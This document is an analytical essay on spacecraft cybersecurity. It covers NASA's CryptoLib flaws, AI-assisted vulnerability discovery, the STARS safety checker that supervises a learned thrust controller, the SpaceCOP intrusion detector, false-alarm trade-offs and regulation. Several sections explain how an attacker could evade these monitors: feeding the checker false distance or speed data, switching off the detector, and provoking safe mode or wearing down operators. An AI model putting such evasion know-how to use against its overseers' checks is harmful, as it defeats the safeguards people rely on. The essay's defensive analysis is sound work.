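The Space.com article *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew* reported that hackers could have seized control of countless missions, including the Mars rovers. AISLE, the start-up that found the flaw, was more careful in its own account, *Command Injection in NASA CryptoLib (CVE-2025-59534)*. It warned that an attacker could read cryptographic keys, insert false telemetry and potentially affect the systems that send commands. AISLE sells the tool that found the flaw, and its account names no mission that used the faulty login.

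The official record, MITRE's *CryptoLib command Injection vulnerability in initialize_kerberos_keytab_file_login()* (2025), repeats the description and severity score of 7.3 out of 10 from the project's security advisory. An attacker needed local access, through either an account on the computer or an earlier break-in, and the attack worked only if someone else took some action. The American cybersecurity agency CISA added that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers could not automate the attack, but that a successful one would give them total control of the affected software. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59534*, the processes at risk run in the ground station.

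AISLE and the Space.com article also acknowledge that exploiting the flaw required local access, though the article does so several paragraphs after mentioning the Mars rovers. An intruder who met these conditions would already have been inside the control centre. The flaw was serious because it could have let an intruder with limited access reach the keys, but it did not allow an outsider with only an antenna to command a rover.

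The article's headline also overstates what happened by crediting AI with finding and fixing the flaw in four days. The faulty code dated from 15 September 2022, and AISLE reported it 1,100 days later, on 19 September 2025. Donovan Ice, who maintains CryptoLib, proposed a fix within hours. An AISLE researcher reviewed it, NASA released it on 22 September, and the public advisory followed the next day. So a person wrote the fix, and the four days cover the time from the report to the advisory, not the time operators took to install the fix.

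Other CryptoLib flaws are more relevant to spacecraft. NASA (2025) reported one in the code that processes incoming telecommands, a task normally done on the spacecraft. The software did not check the length stated in each message before subtracting 1 from it. If the stated length was 0, the result should have been −1, but the software stored it in a form that cannot hold negative numbers, so it became 65,535. The software then used memory far beyond the end of the message. Operators would have to repair a satellite carrying that code by radio.

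### What radio can change

Kaczmarek's claim about hardware is mostly right. Whether software can be repaired after launch depends on what the designers left changeable and whether the spacecraft can still receive commands.

| What is wrong | Can operators change it by radio? |
|---|---|
| Settings, such as a threshold or a control gain | Usually, with a short command |
| Flight software | Usually, if it is stored in rewritable memory |
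| A learned model | Usually, by replacing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if the file fits through the uplink |
| Software in read-only memory | No |
| Hardware | No, though software can sometimes work around the broken part |
| Anything on a spacecraft that no longer accepts commands | No |

The last row matters most in an attack. Unlike a failed part, an intruder who has taken over the flight software might deliberately lock the operator out by replacing the cryptographic keys or switching off the receiver. The operator could then be unable to repair the spacecraft even though its hardware still works.

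Spacecraft have occasionally been physically serviced in orbit. In September 2008 a unit that formatted scientific data aboard the Hubble Space Telescope failed. Controllers radioed commands to switch to a backup, and astronauts replaced the unit in May 2009. But Hubble was designed for such visits, and it orbits within reach of a crewed spacecraft. Since 2020 two robotic vehicles have docked with ageing communications satellites and taken over their propulsion. That keeps a satellite in position when its fuel runs low, but it doesn't replace a computer or remove malicious software. Most satellites have no servicing vehicle available, and any that arrived would first have to dock safely.

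### How engineers repaired Voyager 1

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, shows that even a very distant spacecraft can be repaired. On 14 November 2023, about 24 billion kilometres away, it stopped sending readable data, though its radio signal still reached Earth and it still received commands. In early March 2024, engineers sent a command that made the probe return a copy of the memory in the computer that packages its data (NASA, 2024). About 3% of that memory was corrupted, and the team traced the problem to a single chip. A particle from space may have hit the chip, or the chip may have worn out.

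Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers moved the code it had held. Because no single stretch of free memory could hold all of it, they split the code into sections, stored these in different places and corrected every reference to the old locations. On 18 April 2024, they sent the part that packages engineering data. A signal took 22½ hours each way, and they learned on 20 April that the change had worked. NASA later reported that the probe had returned to normal science operations.

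The outage lasted 158 days until that first success. One exchange of signals took 45 hours, about 1% of that time, so even 20 consecutive exchanges would have taken less than a quarter of it. Most of the delay came from working out what was wrong and how to fit a repair into a very old computer.

Voyager 1 could wait for a repair because it had no obstacle to avoid and its condition was not getting worse by the hour. It also had no learned software and no intruder. The repair worked because the probe could still receive commands, send back the contents of its memory and had some spare memory. An attacker with enough access could remove any of these conditions.

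The repair left Voyager 1 with the same aging hardware. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that the data stopped again on 14 November 2026, three years to the day after the first failure. According to IBTimes UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*, NASA suspects the computer that collects and formats the data, and finding the cause could take weeks or longer. Antena 3's *Voyager 1, în pericol* cites a NASA spokesperson who told CNN that the problem was still unresolved. The new fault may be unrelated to the old one.

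### An update, step by step

When an operator learns of a flaw in its satellite's copy of CryptoLib, its engineers first try to reproduce the flaw on the ground, using the same version and settings. If they can't, they won't know whether a change has fixed it. This step depends on accurate records, because the software in orbit may differ from the last archived version.

They then write a fix, or adapt the one from CryptoLib's maintainers, and test it on a ground copy of the satellite. The fix has to stop the fault without breaking anything else. As Hitomi showed, safe mode and its thruster settings need the same testing, even if the update isn't supposed to change them.

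The upload comes next. If the complete software is 6 megabytes, or 48 million bits, and the uplink carries 16,000 bits per second, sending it takes

48,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 3,000 seconds,

or five contact windows of ten minutes each. (These figures are for illustration.) Engineers therefore send it in numbered pieces and repeat any that get lost. If only 60 kilobytes have changed, they can send those alone in 30 seconds. A partial update is quicker but has to match the software on board exactly, or the new code will refer to things that are somewhere else.

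Before using the update, the satellite checks that all the pieces have arrived and that the complete update carries valid cryptographic proof of its origin. It stores the new version beside the old one and restarts. A common precaution is a timer that automatically returns the satellite to the old version unless the operator confirms within a set time that everything works. The timer has to run longer than the longest gap between contact windows, or the satellite will discard a good update because the operator couldn't confirm it in time.

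The timer is especially important with CryptoLib because a bad update could make the library reject every telecommand, including the one meant to repair it. A fallback that needs no command can still recover the satellite.

Keeping the old version as a fallback creates a security problem, because an attacker who can force a restart into it can exploit the original flaw again. Operators can delete the old version once they trust the new one, but they can't alter a last-resort copy in read-only memory. It is sensible to keep that copy's functions to a minimum and switch to up-to-date software soon after every emergency restart. OPS-SAT's reset returned the satellite to a known state, but such a state can still be insecure.

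### Why a learned model is harder to update

Engineers could fix CryptoLib by correcting the faulty lines of code. But if a docking model misjudges distances when sunlight hits a particular panel, they have to collect examples, correct the labels and retrain the model, which may change most of its weights. The new file can be many times larger than a software patch, and the retrained model may fail on images that the old one handled well.

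Reproducing the fault can be difficult too. Engineers need the image that caused it, but a satellite that sends down only its results may have already deleted it. They also need to test the version that will fly, because developers often save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits on the satellite than on the ground, which can change the model's output.

Testing then gives only a statistical result. A model that fails on 1 picture in 1,000 would get through 3,000 randomly chosen test pictures without a single error about

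0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of the time. So 3,000 correct answers are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for pictures of that kind. They say much less about an attacker, who doesn't choose pictures at random.

Learned models are easier to switch off than command-checking software because a satellite can often work without them. If engineers find that a cloud filter has been poisoned, they can disable it with a short command and have the satellite send down every picture until they have a replacement.

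### The exposure window

An operator's risk is greatest between the day a flaw becomes public and the day its last satellite has the fix. Before disclosure, an attacker has to find the flaw alone. Afterwards, everyone can read about it. Take a company with 40 satellites and a flaw whose fix is available on the day of disclosure:

| Work | Days needed | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which satellites have the faulty version | 3 | 3 |
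| Adapt the fix to their software | 10 | 13 |
| Test it on the ground copy | 21 | 34 |
| Try it on one satellite | 7 | 41 |
| Update the other 39, three a day | 13 | 54 |

The *exposure window* in this invented example is 54 days. If one satellite were in safe mode and the company couldn't update it until day 84, the window would be 84 days, even though the other 39 had been updated a month earlier. Doubling the upload rate to six satellites a day would shorten the window by only six days, because preparation and testing take most of the time. Skipping the one-satellite trial would save seven days but would risk sending a bad update to the whole fleet.

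The fix for the CryptoLib login flaw came out a day before the flaw was announced, which was unusually good timing. By contrast, OSV's *CVE-2025-29911* (2025) records a memory error in CryptoLib that became public on 17 March 2025, when no patched version was known. Operators then had to wait for a fix, in addition to their own preparation time, or write one themselves.

The attacker's speed also matters. If building a working attack took 60 days, the company in the example would finish installing the fix first. If AI cut that time to 5 days, the last satellites would be open to attack for 49 days. If the attack would have taken only 10 days without AI, cutting it to 5 would add just 5 days of danger. AI therefore increases the risk most where attackers used to be slower than the people installing the fix.

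### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AISLE's tool followed the username through several files, from the settings to the point where the operating system received it. The company says human reviewers and ordinary checking programs had missed the connection. This advantage is plausible because someone reading one function at a time may see nothing wrong in any of them.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the result wasn't a fluke. In August, AISLE, which the AI company Cohere has since acquired, reported six flaws of high or critical severity in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. One had been in the code for 19 years. In September it announced 16 flaws in Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Outsiders can check each published flaw, but the figures can't show how reliable the tool is, because a company that sells such a tool has reason to publicise its successes and not its false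 alarms.

People were finding many flaws in space software by other means. The CryptoLib length error was found by *fuzz testing*, in which a program sends huge numbers of malformed messages to another program and watches for crashes. Havermans, Baumgaertner and colleagues, from the IMDEA Software Institute in Spain and ESA, used the technique on five open-source programs that implement space communication protocols. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues (2025) from the company VisionSpace listed 34 flaws in seven open-source products in *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*.

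| Software | Purpose | Flaws | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamcs | Mission control | 8 | 1 |
| OpenC3 COSMOS | Mission control | 7 | 4 |
| NASA AIT-Core | Ground systems for instruments and small satellites | 6 | 1 |
| NASA Open MCT | Displaying telemetry | 3 | 0 |
| NASA cFS | Flight software | 4 | 1 |
| NASA F Prime | Flight software | 3 | 2 |
| NASA CryptoLib | Protecting the link, at either end | 3 | 0 |

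AIT-Core is a toolkit for the ground, although the slides class it as onboard software. With AIT-Core counted as ground software, 24 of the 34 flaws are in programs that operators can update without a radio link. Two of the three demonstrations also started on the ground, by tricking an operator into opening something malicious. In the third, a rogue ground station ran its own code on a spacecraft that used cFS. A working cryptographic check should stop most attacks of that kind before they reach the faulty code, so flaws in CryptoLib deserve attention.

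Red Hot Cyber's *Satellites Under Hackers' Control* (2025) reports VisionSpace's conclusion that hacking a satellite is much easier and cheaper than using an anti-satellite weapon. That is surely true, but hardly anyone can afford such a weapon, so the comparison does not show that hacking a satellite is easy or cheap.

The names and number of flaws are not good guides to danger. The VisionSpace slides list a CryptoLib flaw called "Spacecraft Hijacking" with a severity of "low". According to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-46674*, a related flaw involves functions that were unfinished and not intended for use in flight. The website *nasa cryptolib Vulnerabilities* lists 27 CryptoLib flaws published since 2024, none of them in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but an operator might not recognise such an attack, and attack code is publicly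 available for most of the 27.

Code may still contain other flaws after one is found. NVD's *CVE-2026-22697 Detail* describes a memory error in CryptoLib's connection to the same kind of key server. NASA fixed the error in version 1.4.3, the release after the one that fixed the login flaw.

For software on the ground, AI discovery of flaws probably favours defenders, provided the maintainers respond as quickly as Ice did and operators install the fix. Defenders are worse off in orbit. An open-source fix reveals the flaw to everyone, sometimes before the official announcement. In October 2026, AISLE's researchers described tests in which language models searched public code changes for unannounced flaws. Defenders can use such a search to start work early, but attackers can use it too, and they don't have to spend 21 days testing on a copy of the satellite.

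### Preparing for attacks nobody has listed

Lin, Abney and colleagues, mostly philosophers and engineers at California Polytechnic State University, argue in *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) that a failure of imagination is itself a major risk. They complain that public discussion keeps returning to a few generic cases, such as hacking a satellite or jamming its signals. Their remedy is the ICARUS matrix, a set of lists whose entries users can combine into more than 4 million "scenario-prompts". They also describe 42 scenarios of their own as a starting set.

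Combining lists produces big numbers very quickly. Five lists of 21 entries give

21⁵ = 4,084,101

combinations. A prompt is only the beginning of an idea, and many combinations will make little sense. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of 4 million would need about 380 working years. The number is therefore no measure of how well anyone is prepared, and Lin and colleagues don't present it as one. They call their work an "imagination-pump" and say that a complete set of scenarios isn't possible.

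This seems useful for getting specialists out of their habits. A prompt about a sensor with a small error might have led DART's engineers to plan for one.

The CryptoLib login flaw does not support this approach as well. Command injection has its own entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and programmers have known for decades not to build commands this way. Finding the flaw required checking the code for a known mistake rather than imagining a new attack. A mission with little money for security would probably gain more from that kind of checking than from inventing another scenario.

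A list can help indirectly against a new attack, because very different attacks often have the same few effects on a spacecraft, such as a flat battery, an empty tank, a wrong attitude or a lost command link. Engineers can prepare for those effects without knowing the cause. Nobody planned for one of Voyager 1's chips to fail 46 years after its 1977 launch, but engineers could read the spacecraft's memory, rewrite it and use the remaining space. An intelligent attacker would target these abilities, so they are worth protecting before almost anything else on board.

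A mission team could also test whether its defences work against attacks they were not designed for. It could design the defences using, say, 35 of the 42 scenarios on its list, then have someone else run the other seven in a simulator without warning. If the defences work only against the 35, the team should expect the next new attack to get through.

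## Two onboard safeguards: a safety checker and an intrusion detector

A safeguard can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. A program that stops a spacecraft from approaching another one too fast will block a dangerous burn whether a bug, a badly trained model or an intruder caused it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has built such a program to supervise a learned controller. The Aerospace Corporation's SpaceCOP instead looks for signs of an intruder in the spacecraft's software. Both run on board, so they don't have to wait for a contact window.

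### The controller, the checker and the operator

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes STARS, a three-year programme on satellites that inspect or service other satellites. In its design, a neural network chooses the thrust, a checker corrects it and a person supervises both. The network learns on the ground through reinforcement learning in a simulator. It is small, with about 70,000 adjustable numbers in the version that engineers tested on spacecraft processors.

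This is a form of runtime assurance. The checker sits between the network and the hardware, and receives each proposed command before the thrusters do. If the command keeps the spacecraft within its limits, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the checker can switch to a backup controller that engineers have already verified, or it can look for the nearest safe command:

minimise the difference between actual and proposed thrust, while keeping within every limit.

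STARS mostly used this second method, which leaves the network as much freedom as the limits allow. The team developed limits for 14 aspects of a flight, including speed, separation, temperature and battery charge. A few, such as total fuel use, did not fit the method, so the checker switches to a backup for those.

A safety checker is attractive because engineers can examine its short list of limits, but not the network's 70,000 numbers. The STARS team also tried to prove the network itself safe. With researchers at Stanford, it proved that a spacecraft steered by a docking network would always reach its target and never crash, but only for motion in two dimensions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs still work only for small networks and simple motion.

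Before a mission, the operator picks a network trained for the right priorities, such as saving fuel. During the mission, the operator doesn't approve each action but can change the limits, switch them off or send scripted commands that override the network. Hobbs and colleagues describe ordinary safe mode as a rudimentary version of the same safeguard, but the STARS checker is meant to keep the mission going.

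*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) reports, from 880 training experiments, that a network trained with a checker sometimes comes to depend on it. The network may learn to fly close to the limits because the checker always corrects it. Penalising the network for each correction discourages this. If an attacker disabled the checker, the controller could take more risks than one trained without one.

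### What the tests covered

The team tested the design on drones, on a laboratory platform and on processors, but not in orbit. In the drone tests, quadrotors flew in a cage to imitate how satellites move around each other. The network and checker kept doing their task and stayed within their limits despite disturbances. But the drones got their positions from a motion-capture system in the laboratory, according to *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024). A spacecraft would have to rely on its own sensors.

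In a test at the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller, and the checker kept a simulated sensor from pointing into a forbidden cone, such as one around the Sun. This supports the claim that the checker works with any controller, learned or human.

The processor tests were meant to show whether spacecraft computers, which are often years behind those on Earth, are fast enough. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) estimated that an inspecting satellite needs at most ten commands a second, or one every 100 milliseconds. They timed three types of checker on three commercial boards and one board that tolerates some radiation. The table gives times in milliseconds for the checker alone.

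| How the checker decides | Typical, radiation-tolerant board | Longest, radiation-tolerant board | Longest, commercial boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies limits worked out in advance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 148 |
| Simulates a backup manoeuvre each time | 0.5–5.6 | 9.2 | 543 |
| Predicts the next position and searches for a safe command | 3.9–14.9 | 60,000 (cut off) | 579 |

The first type is clearly fast enough on the radiation-tolerant board. Hobbs and colleagues summarise the results too favourably, writing that most versions stayed "well below 2 milliseconds" on both kinds of board. On the commercial boards, every version with a checker took more than 4 milliseconds at its slowest. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that only the third type is too slow, though their tables also contain the 148 and 543 milliseconds shown above. Those two delays would hardly matter, because a spacecraft travelling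 at 0.4 metres per second moves 6 centimetres in 148 milliseconds and 22 centimetres in 543. The researchers stopped the third type after 60 seconds, in which time the spacecraft would move 24 metres.

The radiation-tolerant board probably did so well partly because it ran C++ programs, while the commercial boards ran slower Python code. The team did not test a radiation-hardened processor, which is the most rugged kind and suits long missions but is usually the slowest.

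All these tests concerned a controller that makes bad choices. None of them was an attack, and none gave the checker deliberately false data.

### A speed limit with true and false data

The docking benchmark in *Ablation Study* shows what false data would do. Its speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer to its target:

maximum speed = 0.2 m/s + 2n × distance.

Here n is 0.001027 per second, the rate at which the target circles the Earth (one lap in about 102 minutes). At 100 metres and 30 metres the limits are

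0.2 + 0.002054 × 100 ≈ 0.405 m/s

0.2 + 0.002054 × 30 ≈ 0.262 m/s.

Suppose the 12-kilogram spacecraft is 100 metres away and closing at 0.38 metres per second, and the network asks for a full thrust of 1 newton towards the target. In one second that would add 1 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.083 metres per second and bring the speed to 0.463, which is over the limit. The limit leaves room for only another 0.025, so the checker reduces the thrust to about

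12 × 0.025 = 0.3 newtons.

(The real calculation also allows for orbital motion and starts to hold the spacecraft back before it reaches the limit.)

Even with correct data, a checker will enforce any mistake in the rule engineers wrote. In this rule, the speed limit is 0.241 metres per second at the edge of the docking zone, 20 metres from the target, but the benchmark counts any arrival above 0.2 as a crash. A spacecraft could therefore obey the limit all the way and still crash. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024) uses a later version that measures distance from the edge of the docking zone, so the limit there is exactly 0.2.

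Suppose an attacker adds 70 metres to every distance reading. When the spacecraft is 30 metres away, the checker receives a reading of 100 metres and approves a speed of 0.40 metres per second, about 50% above the true limit. At the edge of the docking zone, it receives a reading of 90 metres instead of 20 and still allows 0.385 metres per second, nearly twice the crash speed. The checker would be working as designed, and its records would show no violation.

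Such a large distance error might be noticed, and a small one would have little effect because each false metre raises the speed limit by only 2 millimetres per second. An error of 5 metres would add 1 centimetre per second. False speed readings are more dangerous. DART's receiver was wrong by 0.6 metres per second, which is more than the entire speed limit at 100 metres. With that error, a spacecraft closing at 1 metre per second could appear to be closing at 0.4 and pass the check.

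### What SpaceCOP watches

The STARS checker would also miss an intruder who stayed within its limits while, for instance, copying pictures or altering stored files. *SpaceCOP* (Bailey and Tinney, 2026) describes a program that looks for such activity. Bailey and Tinney, who work at the Aerospace Corporation, presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the research. The program raises alarms but doesn't yet block anything.

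Bailey and Tinney point out that a valid command can still be malicious, since an intruder in the control centre may have the operator's keys. Their examples include a thruster command outside any planned manoeuvre and an authorised command that switches off a protection.

SpaceCOP monitors messages on the software bus of cFS, NASA's flight software framework. It looks for unknown messages, floods of messages, suspicious settings and unexpected jumps in the clock. It also compares important files with stored fingerprints, and watches for new programs, heavy use of memory or processing power, and unusual requests to the operating system. Most of its rules describe behaviour rather than particular malware, so they have some chance of catching a new attack. For example, a program that reads a cryptographic key it has never needed before is suspicious even if nobody has seen that program before.

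There is also an early version of a learned component, which uses *autoencoders*, networks that compress a message to a few numbers and then try to rebuild it. A network trained only on normal reaction wheel data will rebuild normal data well and unusual data badly, so a large error triggers an alarm. The laboratory training data came from a script of normal behaviour. A real satellite will sooner or later do something harmless that the script left out, which could trigger a false alarm.

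Unusual activity is easier to spot on a spacecraft than on office computers, where people install programs and open new websites all day. A satellite may run the same few programs for years, and its operators usually plan commands in advance. For example, a thruster command on Tuesday deserves attention if the next manoeuvre is due on Thursday.

Onboard autonomy weakens this advantage. Onboard software determines when a Starlink satellite manoeuvres, and Perseverance's planner reschedules the rover's daily activities. A detector on such a spacecraft could check whether a burn matches the onboard plan and whether a collision warning justified it, but an intruder who controlled the planner could falsify the plan too. Bailey and Tinney recommend letting the detector's definition of normal behaviour change over the mission. This makes sense as hardware ages, but a patient intruder could change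 the satellite's behaviour slowly enough for the detector to accept it.

The open-source version of SpaceCOP runs inside cFS, where Vanlyssel and colleagues found that one program can shut down another. An intruder might therefore be able to switch off the detector first. The closed-source version runs in a separate environment to make this harder.

Bailey and Tinney give no figures for how many attacks SpaceCOP catches or how many false alarms it raises. They call it effective because it doesn't overload the computer, but this shows only that a spacecraft has enough computing power to run it.

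### A particle or an intruder

*Guardians of the Galaxy* (Abbasi, Falco and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The 40 specialists discussed, among other topics, why radiation damage and attacks are hard to tell apart.

A computer stores the number 50 as 00110010. If a particle of radiation flips the first digit, the number becomes 10110010, or 178. If this number is the temperature at which a heater switches off, the satellite will overheat whether a particle or an intruder changed it. A common protection keeps three copies of each number and uses the value that at least two of them share. This restores the 50 without identifying why one copy was different, so evidence of the cause may be lost. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers could also time their interference to coincide with a solar flare or a passage through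 a radiation belt, so that operators blame the environment.

The first three columns below follow Bailey and Tinney. The last column suggests a check that might help.

| Observation | Possible fault | Possible attack | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock jumps | Drifting oscillator or bad time update | Spoofed time signal | Compare with a second clock |
| A sensor gives an odd reading | Radiation or a broken sensor | False data | Compare with a different kind of sensor |
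| An unknown program starts | Restart or maintenance | Malware | Compare with the list of approved programs |
| The processor is overloaded | Software loop or recovery from a fault | Deliberate overload | Find out which program is responsible |
| Messages go missing | Poor radio conditions | Jamming or flooding | Compare with other ground stations |

A pattern over several days can reveal more than a single event. Suppose radiation changes 10 out of a million stored numbers at random each day. The probability that it changes one particular threshold is 1 in 100,000 each day, and the probability that it does so three days in a row is 1 in a million billion. Repeated changes to the same threshold therefore suggest an intruder or a damaged memory cell. To tell which, engineers could move the threshold to another part of the memory. An intruder would probably change it again there, but the damaged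 cell would no longer affect it.

Engineers can look for such patterns only if the records survive. The seminar's participants recommended logging every correction, keeping the log through restarts and sending it to the ground in small pieces over several contact windows. They also wanted detectors to account for known radiation zones and solar activity. These are proposals rather than test results. They also identified a shortage of realistic attack data that researchers can share, which makes any detector hard to evaluate.

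Attackers have disguised sabotage as wear before, though not in space. The Stuxnet malware made centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant run too fast for short periods. Abbasi and colleagues write that the changes were brief enough to avoid immediate failure but damaged the machines over time. A spacecraft's reaction wheels also spin and wear out, so similar sabotage might look like normal wear.

### What an automatic response would cost

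Detecting an attack on board does little good if the satellite must then wait for people to respond. Nick Cohen, a cyberdefence specialist at The Aerospace Corporation, imagines half an hour for the alert to arrive, half an hour to evaluate it and an hour or two to respond, in the company's account of an earlier DEF CON demonstration. That adds up to two to three hours, and a satellite with long gaps between contact windows would need more. An automatic response could take effect immediately, but false alarms would trigger it too.

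| Response | Benefit in an attack | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Keeps evidence for people on the ground | Very little; uses some storage and downlink |
| Block a command | Stops one harmful action and leaves everything else running | May block an avoidance manoeuvre or a rescue command |
| Restart the computer | Removes malware that exists only in temporary memory | Interrupts the mission, may erase evidence and could be disastrous during a landing |
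| Enter safe mode | Stops most activity and gives people time | Costs hours or days of work and depends on a mode that may have faults of its own |

The seminar's working group on responses wanted any containment to leave operators able to see and command the spacecraft. It also proposed testing whether an action would be safe even if the cause turned out to be natural. Logging nearly always passes this test. Blocking a command to overwrite the flight software usually does too, because an update can wait. Blocking a thruster command is riskier, because coasting may be the more dangerous choice.

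False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare and checks are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector checks the satellite every second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so it will raise

31,536,000 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 32 false alarms a year.

If the satellite suffers one attack every ten years and the detector catches 90% of attacks, the detector will raise an average of 0.09 real alarms a year. About one alarm in 350 will be real. If every alarm puts the satellite into safe mode for a day, the satellite will lose about a month each year to false alarms. If the satellite only logs the alarms, an engineer will have about 32 entries a year to review. A fleet of 9,800 satellites would produce about 850 alarms a day.

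Requiring a second sign before any drastic response would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the second sign appears by chance after one in 1,000 false alarms, and in 90% of the attacks that the first check detects. The satellite would then have about 0.03 false alarms and 0.08 correct ones a year, so roughly 70% of alarms would be real. But this works only if the two signs are independent. A solar storm, for example, could trigger both by corrupting a sensor and overloading the processor at the same time.

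### Provoking the response on purpose

An attacker who knows how a satellite responds to threats can exploit that response. Suppose a satellite enters safe mode whenever it receives too many malformed messages. Someone with a transmitter but no cryptographic keys could send such messages whenever the satellite passed overhead. If each recovery took a day, one successful burst a day would keep the satellite out of service without the attacker ever breaking in. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers could turn an automatic defender against the system it protects. They also note that safe mode can be less resilient than normal operation, so the first attack might make a second one easier.

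The satellite should therefore do no more than log and filter messages that fail the cryptographic check. It could also limit itself to one automatic safe mode a week unless operators approve another. But an attacker might use that one up with a harmless provocation and launch the real attack the next day, so the satellite would still need narrower responses, such as refusing software changes.

False alarms can also wear operators down. An attacker who triggers the same alarm every night for a month may persuade them to raise the threshold or switch the alarm off. SpaceCOP could report that its settings had changed, but operators would have no reason to be suspicious of changes they had made themselves.

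### Independent sensors, overrides and fallbacks

A second distance sensor would remove much of the danger in the docking example. Suppose the camera measures 100 metres and a laser measures 30. If the checker always uses the smaller figure, the speed limit is 0.262 metres per second, and an attacker has to falsify both readings to raise it. Falsifying only one can slow or stop the approach but can't speed it up. However, a single faulty sensor can also prevent docking.

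A second sensor helps even if it works only at close range. At the falsely approved 0.385 metres per second, the benchmark spacecraft can stop with full reverse thrust in

0.385² ÷ (2 × 0.083) ≈ 0.9 metres.

A correct reading a few metres before contact would therefore leave room to stop, provided the thrusters responded and pointed the right way. The evidence for independent sensors comes mainly from accidents. NASA and JAXA both recommended independent measurements after DART and Hitomi acted on wrong data. STARS has published no test in which one sensor gave false readings while another gave correct ones.

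Designers must also decide whether an operator's scripted commands can bypass the checker. A bypass would also be available to someone with stolen keys, but without one, a checker with false data may block the command that would save the spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues say the checker can supervise scripted commands as well, which seems the better default. A separate key, kept off the ordinary control network, could allow a bypass in an emergency. The same key should protect changes to the checker's limits, because an intruder who can switch off a limit doesn't need to feed the checker false data.

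The value of a working command channel is well documented. Engineers could repair Voyager 1 because it still received commands, but they could not stop DART, which had no command link. There is less evidence that people would use an override well. The STARS team connected its operator interface to the drone tests but left a study with experienced spacecraft operators for later.

Fallbacks need testing because they take over when something else has already failed. Hitomi's thruster-based safe mode used untested settings and destroyed the satellite. The 60-second delays in the processor tests show that a checker can also fail by not producing a result in time. A simple timer could switch control to a backup if the checker produces no result within 100 milliseconds, and engineers could test this by stalling the checker during a simulated approach.

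One of the limits in STARS needs no working backup. It requires the spacecraft to follow a path that would keep it clear of the target for an extended period if the thrusters never fired again. As long as its position and speed were correct when it joined that path, later false data can't cause a collision unless the thrusters fire in response, so switching them off is a safe response to almost any alarm. This protection ends on the final approach, because the spacecraft has to be on course to touch the target to dock.

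## What the rules require of operators: NASA and the European Union

An operator with a tight budget may leave out a safety checker or an intrusion detector unless a customer or regulator insists on one. We can gauge how much the current rules demand by checking whether they require that people be able to regain control of a spacecraft after an attack, that people be able to repair its software after launch, and that someone test its onboard AI against attack.

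None of the main American, European and international rules clearly requires all three of spacecraft operators.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Regain control? | Repair after launch? | Test onboard AI against attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's protection standard (2019) | NASA projects begun since February 2019 | No, but it protects control against intruders | No | No |
| US Space Policy Directive 5 (2020) | US agencies; only advice for operators | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice | No |
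| Proposed EU Space Act (2025) | Nobody yet | Indirectly, through plans for continuity and recovery | Indirectly, through risk management | Only as part of general security testing |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Makers and users of "high-risk" AI, which probably includes few spacecraft | People must be able to intervene | No specific duty | Makers must protect the AI against such attacks |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI (1967) | Governments | Disputed | No | No |

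### NASA's compulsory standard and optional guide

In February 2019 a NASA memo warned that civil space missions needed better protection, citing cases in which spacecraft had lost GPS signals they needed. That October the agency's chief engineer issued a standard with six requirements that serve three objectives: keeping unauthorised people from commanding the spacecraft, coping with interference in navigation and timing signals, and reporting unexplained interference. NASA made the standard compulsory for projects begun after 1 February 2019. Older projects had to agree with the chief engineer which requirements to adopt.

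In *NASA Cybersecurity* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, compared three older projects with this standard: the Orion crew capsule, the SPHEREx space telescope, and a power and propulsion module for Gateway, a planned station in lunar orbit.

| Objective | SPHEREx | Orion | Gateway module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep command authority | Not applicable | Met | Met |
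| Survive interference with navigation and timing | Met | Met | Not applicable |
| Detect and report unexplained interference | Met | Met | Met |

"Met" means the project's documents contained matching requirements. The contracts also went beyond the standard in places. Orion's contract required the builder to isolate the functions that control the spacecraft from its other functions, so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the rest. The Gateway module had to use a standard protocol to secure its radio link. SPHEREx had to check commands and reject invalid ones, though not necessarily with cryptography.

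The contracts also obliged the builders to show that they had met the requirements, but this didn't guarantee that they would meet them all before flight. When NASA's independent software reviewers examined Artemis I, Orion's uncrewed test flight of 2022, they found that the contractor had not addressed every cybersecurity requirement. NASA either resolved the problems or accepted the risk. The reviewers told GAO they were comfortable with those decisions because nobody was on board.

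The auditors chose these three from the 34 major projects NASA had at the time to cover different centres and stages of development, so the results don't represent the whole agency. The review is good evidence of what the three contracts required, but not of how well the spacecraft would withstand an attack, because it was too early for results from the projects' cybersecurity tests. The review also left out ground systems, where the best-documented attacks have taken place, and none of the requirements it describes concerns a learned model.

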